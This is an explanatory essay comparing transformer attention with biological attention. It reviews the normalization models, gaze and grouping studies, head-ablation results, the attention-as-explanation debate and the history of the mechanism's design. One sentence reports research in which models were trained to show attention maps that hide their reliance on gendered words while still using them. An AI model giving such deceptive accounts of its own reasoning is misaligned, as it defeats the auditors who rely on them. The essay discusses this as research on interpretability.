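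Buonomano also objects that transformer attention multiplies activations by other activations, which he considers awkward for neurons. Most operations in neural networks multiply activations by a matrix of parameters instead. Gain does multiply a neuron's response by an attention signal, but on a small scale. Comparing long vectors from every pair of positions would need far more machinery, although some researchers have proposed biological circuits for it.

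### How softmax differs from divisive normalization

The formulas for softmax and divisive normalization look alike:

attention weight = exp(s_j) / (the sum of exp(s_m) over all items m)

response = A_j E_j / (σ + the sum of A_m E_m over the pool)

Transformer softmax and the normalization model of visual attention both divide the quantity for one item by a total that includes its competitors. The two formulas are identical if the constant σ is zero and the attentional gain A_j times the stimulus drive E_j equals exp(s_j), where s_j is the transformer's attention score. Doubling A_j then has the same effect as adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to s_j, because exponentials turn addition into multiplication.

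The constant σ makes an important difference. In the table, σ is 1 and attention doubles the gain for the first of two equal stimuli. The scores are the natural logarithms of A × E, so that softmax and normalization start from the same quantities.

| Stimuli | A × E | Normalized responses | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 and 10 | 0.645 and 0.323 | 0.667 and 0.333 |
| Weak | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.154 and 0.077 | 0.667 and 0.333 |

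Normalization produces smaller responses to weaker stimuli, but softmax produces the same weights for weaker stimuli as for stronger ones, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The sink logit b in OpenAI's gpt-oss models removes this mismatch by adding exp(b) to the softmax denominator. With b = 0, the added term is 1, and softmax gives exactly the normalized responses in the table.

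The two results still have different uses. A normalized response of 0.645 is the signal that the neuron sends to other neurons, whereas an attention weight of 0.645 is a mixing coefficient that has an effect only when the network multiplies a value by it. If the values were (10, 0) and (0, 10), the head would pass on the blend (6.45, 3.23) and discard the attention weights.

Neighbouring neurons in the brain also share parts of their normalization pools, the groups of neurons whose activity scales down each neuron's response, whereas a transformer normalizes attention weights separately for each query. The same coat can therefore get a large weight for one token and a small weight for another.

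Lindsay sees a closer match to normalization in squeeze-and-excitation networks, which are convolutional networks that multiply each channel by a factor computed from the activity of all the channels in the layer. The scaled channels remain separate, as neurons' responses do.

### Does it unfold in time?

Human attention changes as a person looks at a scene. Lindsay describes evidence that attention can spread slowly through an object as a person mentally traces its parts. People also tend not to look back at places they have just attended to, which requires some memory of where they have looked. Much of this processing relies on recurrent connections in the brain, especially in crowded scenes.

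According to Dean Buonomano, transformers have no internal dynamics and no sense of time. A chatbot can't wait ten seconds before answering unless it runs a program to do so. In the interview *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he says transformers do handle order and can distinguish "I am" from "Am I".

Transformer layers run in sequence, so what one layer looks up can depend on what an earlier layer found, much as one eye movement can depend on what the previous one revealed. Given the text "The coat belongs to Anna. Anna is by the clock. Where is the coat's owner?", one layer can use "coat" to find "Anna", and the next can use "Anna" to find "clock". But ViT-Base has 12 layers for every picture, while a person can keep searching a difficult scene for longer.

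Text generation removes this fixed limit. Each new token becomes part of the input, so the model can write an intermediate result and use it later. Buonomano describes this as moving working memory outside the network by lengthening the input. *From generative AI to the brain* similarly describes the context window (the text a model can use at one time) as a record of past states, which gives self-attention a role in working memory.

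Buonomano also writes that transformers keep no memory of their states from the previous step. This is misleading for language models, which normally store the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuse them for each new one. These stored vectors are results of earlier processing, but unlike activity in a recurrent circuit, they don't change afterwards. Many recent models also include recurrent layers.

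*Survey on Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* offers a weaker reply, comparing multiple heads to shifts of human attention because one head can link "it" to "the animal" while another links "it" to "tired". But the heads work simultaneously, so attention doesn't shift from one to another. The change in attention weights from one generated word to the next would be a more accurate comparison.

Attention within a single transformer layer does not unfold as a sequence over time, but a model generating text does attend in ordered steps. How long those steps take has no effect on the result, so pausing the computer between them would not change the answer. Human attention, in contrast, rises and fades within fractions of a second.

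### Closer to priming?

Lindsay concludes that self-attention has less in common with biological attention than earlier recurrent models do. The 2017 transformer's encoder, which reads the source sentence, uses self-attention without recurrence or an obvious top-down signal from the output. Lindsay therefore regards this self-attention as a way to encode the input well rather than as task-specific selection.

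She compares it instead to horizontal interaction, in which neurons at the same level of the visual system influence one another. For tasks that unfold in time, she considers the closest match in psychology to be priming, in which one stimulus changes how a person processes a later one. For example, people may recognise the word "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school". In a transformer, the vector for "doctor" also depends on the words around it.

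This describes context effects in an encoder well, but those effects don't match priming exactly. In an encoder without a mask, later words can change the vectors of earlier ones, whereas in priming an earlier stimulus affects the response to a later one. Lindsay also cites studies in which priming by meaning occurred only when people had attended to the first stimulus.

Reading is a closer parallel to transformer attention. Lindsay reports that people look back at earlier text to work out what a pronoun refers to. Their eyes move to the word they need at that moment, and an attention head that links "it" to "the animal" retrieves similar information.

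Lindsay's conclusion also fits the 2017 encoder better than it fits current language models, most of which have no separate encoder. In these models, the instructions, the source text and the answer so far form a single sequence, and self-attention has the role that cross-attention had in the translation model. When the model is about to write a word, the query at the last position can reflect what should come next in the answer, which is the top-down influence that Lindsay found missing.

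### A defence of the analogy

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, defends the comparison in Antikythera's *Transformers*, a chapter of his online book. He argues that human attention and transformer attention are described at different levels. Psychological theories give attention an important role but don't define it mathematically, so they aren't precise enough for an experiment to show whether the two are related.

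This is true of some theories, but the normalization model makes numerical predictions about single neurons, so researchers can compare at least one account of human attention directly with the transformer formula. The two share a ratio but use the result differently.

Agüera y Arcas also suggests that the dot products and position codes of transformers may be more like discoveries than inventions, since evolution could have found the same solutions. He points out that transformers are very good at problems brains solve, such as following one voice at a noisy party. But two systems can do the same task by different methods. Dynamic convolution, for example, matched self-attention in translation tests without ever comparing one word with another.

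He accepts that the transformer differs from the brain in having no recurrent connections and in how its memory works. A standard transformer has exact access to everything in its context window and no access to anything outside it, whereas people remember the recent past in detail and older events more vaguely. Some newer designs are closer to human memory in this respect. DeepSeek-V4, for example, keeps recent tokens uncompressed and reads older ones mainly in compressed form.

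### The five questions compared

The categories in the table overlap because self-attention and cross-attention in transformers are normally soft. The table's examples are Xu and colleagues' captioning network for soft attention, Mnih and colleagues' glimpse network for hard attention, and the 2017 translation model for cross-attention.

| Kind of attention | What does it weight or choose? | What sets the weights or choice? | Is anything left out? | Does it relieve limited capacity? | Does it unfold in time? |
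|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Vectors for image locations | The image and a recurrent state | No | Partly: one blend per word, after processing the whole image | Yes, word by word |
| Hard | The next place to read | A recurrent state and a random draw | Yes, whatever no glimpse covers | Yes, it avoids processing the rest | Yes, glimpse by glimpse |
| Self-attention | Vectors from the same input | Queries and keys from that input, including any prompt | Only masked items, unless the model uses sparse attention | Each output has a fixed size, but comparing all pairs adds work | Not within a layer, but across layers and generated tokens |
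| Cross-attention | Vectors from the source sentence | Queries from the translation so far, keys from the source | No | Each output has a fixed size, but the source is fully processed | Yes, as the model writes each word |
| Human visual | Places, features and objects | Goals, conspicuous stimuli and past rewards | Signals weaken, and people can miss an event completely | Yes, though this may not be its only purpose | Yes, with and without eye movements |

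The glimpse network is closest to human vision in its limited capacity and its processing over time, but it resembles only overt attention, because each glimpse changes the network's input. Cross-attention is closer to a person following an instruction without moving their eyes, since the input stays the same while the task changes the attention weights. Self-attention is the hardest to compare with human attention, because the comparison depends on whether it is being used to encode a photograph or generate a reply.

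They also depend on whether the comparison is with one head or a whole model. For Wu, a complete description of attention includes a subject who attends, a target, a way of attending and a response. A head has something like a target, but no response of its own. A language model that finds the coat in a description and reports its colour has both a target and a response. To attend in Wu's sense, it would also have to count as a subject with a mind. If it does attend in this sense, its heads are part of how it does so, as V4 neurons are part of how a monkey attends to a red bar.

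## What attention maps show when compared with people

An attention map shows one query's attention weights, usually as bright and dark areas laid over an image or a text. Researchers have read such maps as showing which parts of an image belong together, where a person would look, or what the model relied on for its answer. A map can show one of these correctly without showing the others. For example, if an image patch showing part of a coat gives most of its weight to the rest of the coat, the map groups the coat correctly, but a person might look at the face above it, and the model's answer might depend on neither the coat nor the face.

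Researchers also have many maps to choose from. ViT-Base produces more than 28,000 for a single photograph, one for each query in each head. Many researchers use only the query of the class token, the extra vector from which the network computes its answer, but they still have to pick a head or combine several.

### Does self-attention group similar things?

In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) start from the self-attention formula. The dot product favours matching vectors, so each update should move a patch's vector towards those of similar patches. They identify this with perceptual grouping, people's tendency to see similar parts of an image as belonging together.

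They tested the standard vision transformer and four variants (DeiT, BEiT, Swin and CvT) on 1,800 images. Each image had four rows of shapes that alternated between two groups, such as red shapes and blue ones. The groups differed in hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. For each channel of an attention layer's output, the researchers calculated a grouping index:

|A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

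Here A₁ and A₂ are the channel's average values on the two groups, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The index is 0 if the two averages are equal and 1 if only one group has a nonzero value. In the standard model, the average index was above 0.2 in every layer for every feature, which corresponds to a ratio of 3 to 2. For hue in the first layer, it was above 0.6, or 4 to 1.

This shows that the output distinguishes the two groups, but a channel that simply responded to red would also score highly, so the index can't show that the attention step did the grouping.

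The second experiment tested whether an odd item stands out to the models, as it does to people. It used 2,514 artificial images, each a 7 by 7 grid with one item that differed in colour, size or orientation, and 2,001 photographs of similar objects with one exception. Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged the attention output over all channels and treated the highest point as the model's first "fixation". If that point missed the target, they masked it and moved to the next highest. On the artificial images, most models did no better than chance, even with 100 fixations. On the photographs, other objects nearly always had a higher attention peak than the odd one.

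Mehrani and Tsotsos conclude that self-attention groups things rather than performing attention. Their result on odd items is strong evidence against one kind of bottom-up attention, but only for the map they used. That map shows the attention layer's output, not its attention weights, and averaging hundreds of channels could hide a few that respond to the odd item.

The heads also do more than grouping. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) analysed the learned query and key matrices and found that early layers attend more to similar patches, especially in models trained to classify images. They point out that attending to dissimilar patches can provide useful context. For example, a patch of coat may be easier to identify if the network also uses the patch of face above it.

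### Two dots on one object

Human judgements provide a stricter test of grouping. Adeli and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, showed people photographs with two dots and asked whether both dots were on the same object. Their model starts at one dot and spreads to patches with similar features, much as some psychologists think attention spreads through an object. The best version's predictions correlated with human reaction times at 0.252, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for versions that used features from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. However, when the dots were on different objects, the distance between them affected the model's predictions but made little difference to people.

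Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, tested nine models on what appear to be the same human data, so their study isn't an independent replication. The data come from 72 students and 1,020 combinations of photograph and dot positions. The students kept their eyes on a central dot and answered correctly 90 per cent of the time. They were fastest when the dots were close together on one object.

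This time, the researchers trained a small network to predict reaction times from the model's vectors at the two dots, and tested it on combinations left out of its training. The table shows five of the nine models. DINO is a method of training without labels, and DINOv3 is the latest version included here.

| Model | Training | Correlation with reaction times | Share of noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
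| DINOv3 transformer | No labels, large dataset | 0.348 | 0.83 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt (convolutional) | Imitating a DINOv3 transformer | 0.321 | 0.76 |
| Original DINO transformer | No labels, smaller dataset | 0.298 | 0.71 |
| Supervised transformer | Labels, smaller dataset | 0.249 | 0.59 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt | Labels, smaller dataset | 0.197 | 0.47 |

The noise ceiling, 0.42, is the correlation between the average times of two halves of the students. Comparing the models with this ceiling makes them look better than they are, because both halves are noisy. A model that predicted the true average times perfectly would have a correlation of about √0.42, or 0.65, with each half. DINOv3's correlation is a little over half of that.

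To find out what makes a model's predictions more human-like, the team trained supervised models to imitate DINOv3's table of similarities between every pair of patches. This raised the scores of the two supervised transformers from 0.59 of the ceiling to 0.72 and 0.70. Imitating only DINOv3's class token did not improve the scores. This is good evidence that similarity between patches matters for predicting human grouping.

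The study compared patch vectors, not attention weights, so it is much weaker evidence about attention maps. The DINOv3 ConvNeXt has no self-attention, yet it predicted reaction times better than the original DINO transformer. Human-like grouping therefore doesn't require the transformer's attention mechanism. *Perceptual Group Tokenizer* (2023) takes the reverse approach. It describes a competitive vision model made entirely of grouping operations and shows that self-attention can emerge as a special case of them.

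### Where would a person look?

Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, compared attention weights with human eye movements. They trained 36 vision transformers with 4, 8 or 12 layers, half with DINO and half with labels. They ran the models on a 77-second video of 12 clips that 104 people had watched in an earlier study. For each frame, they treated the brightest point in a head's class-token map as that head's gaze position.

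In the 12-layer DINO models, the five best heads were about as close to the typical human gaze pattern as adults without autism were. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). All the supervised models were further away. However, the team chose those five heads from 72 because they matched human gaze best, so the result doesn't describe the model as a whole.

The researchers also sorted 144 heads from the middle and later layers of the DINO models into three groups:

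- 24 heads attended mainly to faces and were closest to human gaze.
- 92 heads attended to whole people, animals or objects, with sharp outlines.
- 28 heads attended mainly to the background.

Only the first group fits the interpretation of attention as gaze. The largest group better fits the interpretation of attention as grouping, because people don't spread their gaze evenly over a body.

Even the face heads differed from people. They spent 92 per cent of the time on faces, compared with 65 per cent for adults without autism, and nearly three times as long on mouths as those adults did. In a clip of two boys talking, the adults switched between the boys four times, while these heads mostly stayed on one boy. The models processed each frame separately, so they had no information about the movements that help people follow a conversation.

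A second dataset, with 63 viewers and 200 clips, gave similar results for drama. The match was worse for cartoons and worse still for nature films. The heads therefore predict gaze quite well in scenes with human characters, but they aren't a general model of where people look.

Yamamoto and colleagues also dispute the finding that odd items don't stand out. In their tests, the face heads picked out items that differed in colour, size, shape or orientation, as well as a square defined only by the direction of its hatching. But they used just five images, and they measured the attention weights of selected heads instead of the averaged output. Both results could be correct, because a few heads may respond to odd items even if the layer's average output doesn't.

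### Why the training objective matters

The DINO and supervised models in the gaze study had the same architecture and trained on the same images for the same number of rounds, so the difference in their maps must come mainly from the training method.

A supervised model learns to assign each image one of 1,000 labels. It can use any clue that separates the labels, including the background. DINO instead trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student receives small and large crops of an image, while the teacher receives only large ones. The student learns to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. The student's output for a crop of a coat sleeve must therefore be similar to the teacher's output for most of the photograph. This encourages the network to represent what the crops have in common, which is often the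 main object.

DINO also encourages a confident output for each image while spreading the outputs over 65,536 categories that are not defined in advance. Yamamoto and colleagues speculate that this explains the attention to faces. In a sample of 1,000 training images, nearly half showed a recognisable human or animal face. Whether a face is present therefore provides almost one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no feature can provide. A feature present in a tenth of the images would provide only 0.47 bits. The explanation is plausible but untested, and training on images with fewer faces would be a good test.

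Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Teaching Matters*, that attention in vision transformers varies with how they are trained. All the models they compared shared some behaviours, such as having heads that attend to a neighbouring patch, like those in the proof that attention can express convolution.

### When an almost uniform map matches human gaze

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, found that a good match with gaze can hide a large difference. They trained four captioning networks on the same data. Each paired a convolutional or transformer encoder, which processes the image, with a recurrent or transformer decoder, which writes the caption. The recurrent decoders used the additive score of Bahdanau and colleagues, and the transformer decoders used cross-attention.

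The researchers recorded the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. One group described the whole scene, and the other described what a person in the scene was paying attention to. The human upper bound in the table is the average correlation between two people's gaze maps. The third column gives the spread of each map as an equivalent number of equally weighted patches, out of 196.

| | Match, as a share of the human upper bound | Patches covered | Correlation between maps for the two tasks |
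|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 18–26 | 0.66 |
| Recurrent decoders | 81–89% | About 195 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Transformer decoders | 47–74% | 91–148 | 0.34–0.35 |

The recurrent decoders matched gaze best, yet their maps were almost uniform. This is possible because the researchers used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Weights of 0.0052 and 0.0051 rank two patches in the same order as weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Christian and colleagues also suggest that diffuse maps may score higher because they cover places that people look at while exploring a scene.

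The transformer decoders' attention maps were more concentrated than the recurrent decoders' maps and changed more between tasks, even more than human attention did. Even the best of their 32 heads matched human attention less well. The transformer decoders were also larger and deeper, so the type of attention may not explain the whole difference.

These results complicate those of Yamamoto and colleagues but don't contradict them, because one study measured cross-attention over the whole map and the other measured only the peak of a self-attention map. A map with one bright point on a face could score well on the peak measure and badly on the whole-map measure.

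Christian and colleagues also found that the maps predicted brain activity in scans of eight people. They expected the best predictions in the parietal cortex, which helps set spatial priorities, but predictions were worst there. This may be partly because the people kept their eyes still and did a memory task during the scans.

### Did the model rely on what it attended to?

Comparing attention maps with human grouping or gaze does not show whether a model used the parts of the input that the maps highlight. A dispute about this began with recurrent text models that used soft attention to combine the vectors for words.

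In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace kept a trained network's parameters fixed and changed its attention weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often had little effect on the output. For many texts, they also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative film review, they moved the weight away from the word "waste" and the network still classified the review as negative. The original weights also agreed only weakly with other measures of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace concluded that a map of attention weights doesn't explain a prediction.

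In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a network computes its attention weights together with everything else, so weights chosen separately for each text may be ones that no trained network would produce. They made three changes of their own:

1. They gave all the words equal weight. On some datasets this barely reduced accuracy, so those datasets couldn't show whether attention was useful.
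2. They trained complete new networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This was possible to some extent, but the weights usually differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found.
3. They used the original weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. These weights worked better than equal weights or those from the new networks, so they did contain information about which words mattered.

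The two papers disagree partly about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace showed that different attention maps can accompany the same prediction, so no single map is the only possible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that a map can still be informative.

Later work strengthened the case for caution. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained models to give very little attention weight to words such as "he" and "she" while still using them to predict a person's occupation. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues showed that the size of the vectors being added also matters, because a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little.

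An attention map also doesn't show which mechanism produced it. In the earlier three-item example, a dynamic convolution gave the items the same weights as an attention head did, although the convolution never compared the items.

### Removing the heads that match human gaze

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on an attention head is to remove the head and measure how much worse the model does. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did this in 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. People had done the same task with pictures while researchers recorded their gaze and brain activity.

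The team identified "novelty heads", which attend to the item that appears only once, and "repetition heads", which attend to repeated items. It also ranked heads by how much their output helped the model produce the right answer. It then set the outputs of more and more heads to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Heads | Average correlation with human gaze | Accuracy after removal, compared with random removal |
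|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.37 | 14 points higher, with 30% of heads removed |
| Repetition | −0.29 | 11.2 points lower, with 15.5% removed |
| Most helpful for the answer | 0.18 | 42.6 points lower, with 12.5% removed |

The novelty heads matched human gaze in every model, but removing them hurt performance less than removing random heads. The repetition heads attended to the opposite places from people and mattered more. This is the best evidence here that a head's attention map can resemble human gaze without the model relying on that head.

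This result doesn't prove that novelty heads do nothing, because other heads may do the same work when the novelty heads are missing. It also doesn't show why people look at the odd item, because in five of the eight patterns that item is also the answer. The most helpful heads attended to the odd item too, so we can't tell from where a head attends whether it is useful or barely needed by the model.

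Training can also make maps more human-like without making the model more accurate. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) adjusted the self-attention parameters of ViT-Base to match recordings of where people looked. The maps became more human-like on all five measures, and more so than in a control model trained on gaze maps from the wrong images. Accuracy on ImageNet and two harder tests stayed about the same. The change was modest, though. The maps became more concentrated, but closed only about a tenth of the gap with people.

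### High weight on an empty patch

Some vision transformers give high attention weights to patches of plain sky or blank wall. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced this to unusually long patch vectors. In DINOv2, about 2 per cent of the patch vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. They tended to appear where a patch was very similar to its neighbours, so the network could discard the patch's details without losing much information.

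The team trained simple classifiers on individual patch vectors to find out what they contained. The long vectors were worse than normal ones for recovering a patch's position and pixels, but better for identifying the subject of the whole image. This suggests that the network reused the empty patches to store information about the whole image.

The solution was to add a few extra learned vectors, called register tokens, that don't belong to any patch. The network can store information in them, and it discards them at the end. In models trained with registers, the long patch vectors disappeared and the attention maps became much cleaner. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get a similar effect in an existing model without retraining it, by moving the large activations into an extra vector.

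A bright patch over empty sky in an attention map doesn't show where a person would look or which parts of the image form an object. The model may rely on the vector at that position, but for information about the whole image rather than the sky. This differs from the attention sinks in language models that effectively switch an attention head off. The map alone can't show whether a bright position stores information or switches a head off.

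Registers don't make every map reliable. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues report in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that class-token maps in models such as DINO often highlight irrelevant places, because the class token summarises the whole image. They found more information about objects in the interactions between patches. Each layer also mixes the patch vectors, so even a head that relies heavily on one vector may not be relying on the pixels in that patch.

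## How much of the design came from neuroscience

Since some attention heads behave a little like people, it is tempting to assume that transformer attention came from the study of the brain. That assumption mixes three claims:

1. Research on the brain led engineers to the design.
2. The brain computes something similar.
3. Attention works well because it resembles what the brain does.

The first claim is about history, and papers from the time can settle much of it. Testing the second requires experiments on brains, and testing the third requires comparing networks that differ in how brain-like they are. Any of the claims could be true without the others. For example, engineers could arrive at a calculation by trial and error, and neuroscientists could later find it in the brain.

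### A bottleneck and a school exercise

Dzmitry Bahdanau described how he came up with the 2014 attention mechanism in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. Translation networks at the time compressed each source sentence into one vector, and Bahdanau wanted to remove that bottleneck. He first tried to design cursors that would move through the source and target sentences. Then he remembered translation exercises at school, where his gaze had shifted back and forth between the texts, and decided to let the network learn where to look. He called the system RNNSearch. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, added the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper.

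Bahdanau gave this recollection ten years later, but it fits the paper. Bahdanau and colleagues mostly describe their method as a soft search, and "attention" appears in only one paragraph of the main text. Their reference list contains no brain research. The only influence from human vision seems to be Bahdanau's memory of his own eye movements, an everyday observation that required no neuroscience.

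Machine translation was a more direct source. Researchers had long used alignment, which matches the words of a sentence with the words of its translation. Older systems treated the alignment as a hidden variable. Bahdanau and colleagues had the network compute a soft alignment, so that gradient descent could train the alignment and the translation together.

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" tested attention on English-to-French translation. The networks' vocabularies contained only the 30,000 most common words of each language, so the table also gives BLEU scores for sentences containing only those words. Moses was a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase.

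| System | All sentences | No unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Network without attention | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Network with attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Network with attention, trained longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The network with attention scored 8.9 points higher than the one without it. Attention may not account for the whole gain, because the network with attention also read the source sentence in both directions. Moses still scored higher when unknown words were counted, though it had also learned from an extra 418 million words of text in a single language.

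The results for long sentences are better evidence that the bottleneck was the problem. Without attention, scores fell sharply as sentences got longer, but a network with attention that was trained on sentences of up to 50 words did not get worse even at that length. One long test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention started well but later mistranslated this phrase as the French for "based on his state of health". The network with attention translated it correctly.

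### Other routes to the same calculation

Other researchers arrived at similar mechanisms from different starting points. In 2013, Alex Graves built a network that produced handwriting from typed text. It weighted the typed characters using bell curves whose positions it predicted. The curves could only move forward, which suits handwriting. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that this would be a severe limitation in translation, where word order often changes.

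Later in 2014, Graves and two colleagues published the Neural Turing Machine, which reads from an external memory by comparing a query with each memory location. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, note that the Neural Turing Machine uses softmax to make this reading differentiable. Its paper discusses research on human working memory, so psychology is more likely to have influenced this design than that of the translation system.

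Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a related idea in the early 1990s, called fast weights. These are connection strengths that change while a network is in use, unlike parameters. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, explain how they relate to attention. For each item, the network multiplies every entry of the key by every entry of the value and adds the results to a matrix M:

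M = the sum of k_jᵀ v_j over all items j

Multiplying a query by this matrix gives

qM = the sum of (q · k_j) v_j over all items j

This is attention without softmax, usually called linear attention. For the three items in the worked example, the rows of M are (20, 10), (10, 20), (20, 10) and (10, 10). Multiplying the query (1, 0, 1, 0) by M adds the first and third rows, which gives (40, 20). Dividing by the sum of the dot products, 6, gives (6.67, 3.33), which is close to the softmax output of (7.55, 3.35).

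Gershman and colleagues trace the matrix M back to an early memory model by Teuvo Kohonen, which another researcher later used to explain findings about human memory. The rule for updating M is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection gets stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. This line of work therefore has roots in ideas about the brain, but neither the 2014 paper nor the 2017 transformer paper cites Kohonen's model or the fast-weight papers.

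### The reasons given in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with recurrence and convolution on three criteria. In the table, n is the number of tokens, d is the number of entries in each vector, and k is the width of the convolution kernel.

| Criterion | Self-attention | Recurrence | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per layer grows as | n²d | nd² | knd² |
| Steps that must run in order | Fixed number | Grows as n | Fixed number |
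| Longest path between two tokens | Fixed length | Grows as n | Grows as log n at best |

Self-attention does better on the first criterion only when n is smaller than d. According to the formulas, with 512-entry vectors, self-attention needs about 17 times less computation than recurrence for a sentence of 30 tokens, but about 20 times more for a text of 10,000 tokens. The second criterion matters because graphics processors are fastest when they can do many calculations at once. The third matters because a network can more easily learn how distant words are related when signals pass through fewer steps.

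Vaswani and colleagues don't mention the brain as a reason for any of their choices, and none of their 40 references is to neuroscience. They mention one side benefit of attention, that it might make models easier to interpret. In a footnote, they credit Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention, Noam Shazeer with proposing the scaled dot product and multiple heads, and Niki Parmar with building and testing "countless model variants".

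The paper reports some of those variants in a table. Each row changes one thing in the base model, except that the rows on the number of heads also change the size of each head to keep the computation constant. Dropout randomly switches off some activations during training.

| Change | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (8 heads, keys of 64 entries, 6 layers) | 25.8 |
| 1 head | 24.9 |
| 4 heads | 25.5 |
| 16 heads | 25.8 |
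| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 32 entries | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 entries | 25.1 |
| Learned position vectors | 25.7 |
| 2 layers | 23.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |

Eight heads did no better than sixteen, so eight is not a special number. Removing dropout lowered the score more than using a single head did. The team didn't report how much scores varied between training runs, but they typically varied by 0.2 in later translation experiments by Wu and colleagues, so the smallest differences here may be due to chance.

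### Later choices

Later researchers also had to experiment to find out which changes help. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested many published modifications in a single codebase. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were either minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. If a good theory, biological or otherwise, had guided these modifications, more of them should have worked.

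In 2025, Qiu and colleagues chose the gated attention used in recent Qwen models from more than 30 variants for its perplexity and test scores, though biologists also describe gates in neural circuits.

The neuroscientists König and Negrello (2026) write in *The neuroscience of transformers* that biology now has "at most a peripheral role" in progress on transformers, even though they argue that the brain and transformers have a lot in common. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) attributes the split between the two fields mostly to engineering. Computer hardware favors designs that rely on large matrix multiplications, whether or not they are biologically plausible. The choice of the dot product over the additive score in 2017 is one example.

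### The case for an influence

Neuroscience shaped the neural networks that the transformer grew out of. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* lists the first artificial neurons, from 1943, and later work by Kunihiko Fukushima and John Hopfield. Fukushima based his 1980 network, an ancestor of modern convolutional networks, on findings about cells in the visual cortex. The transformer inherited the general idea of simple units with adjustable connections. But it dropped convolution, so the visual cortex had more influence on the design that the transformer replaced than on the transformer itself.

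Hard attention has the closest link to neuroscience. Mnih and colleagues cite research on how people take in a scene by looking at one part after another, and their glimpse sensor resembles the retina. Xu and colleagues also cite research on human vision to explain why a captioning network should focus on parts of an image, but their soft version uses the kind of weighted sum that Bahdanau and colleagues had developed for translation.

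In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues count attention among the ideas that AI took from neuroscience. Their examples include glimpse networks and the 2014 translation system. They are right about glimpse networks, but neither Bahdanau's account nor the translation paper's references support their claim about the translation system.

An indirect influence is harder to rule out. The idea that a mind focuses on what matters is much older than machine learning, and Bengio presumably chose the word "attention" because the mechanism reminded him of that idea. Researchers could have taken from it the general goal of making a network focus on part of its input, but not the specific method of using queries, keys and softmax.

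### A memory model that behaves like softmax

The case that the brain does similar calculations rests mainly on work done after the transformer had succeeded. Much of this work compares attention with memory. For instance, Bricken and Pehlevan showed that attention is close to sparse distributed memory, a model that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988.

In Kanerva's model, every memory and neuron has an address, a long string of 0s and 1s. To store a memory, the model writes its content into all the neurons whose addresses differ from the memory's address in at most d places. To recall something, it averages the contents of all the neurons whose addresses differ from the query in at most d places. The closer a memory's address is to the query, the more neurons they share, and the more that memory contributes to the average.

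A small example shows how this leads to softmax. Suppose addresses have 10 digits, d is 3, and every possible address has a neuron. The table lists how many neurons a memory shares with the query, next to a number that halves at every step.

| Digits that differ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 176 | 92 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Exact halving | 176 | 88 | 44 | 22 | 11 |

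The number of shared neurons falls roughly exponentially with distance, so the model weights its memories much as softmax would. The match requires three assumptions:

1. The queries and keys all have a standard length, as in the comparison with kernel regression.
2. The softmax temperature suits the distance d.
3. There are enough neurons near the memories for the counts to be accurate.

The match fails for distant memories, which share no neurons with the query. This hardly matters with the longer addresses that Bricken and Pehlevan consider, because softmax then gives those memories almost no weight.

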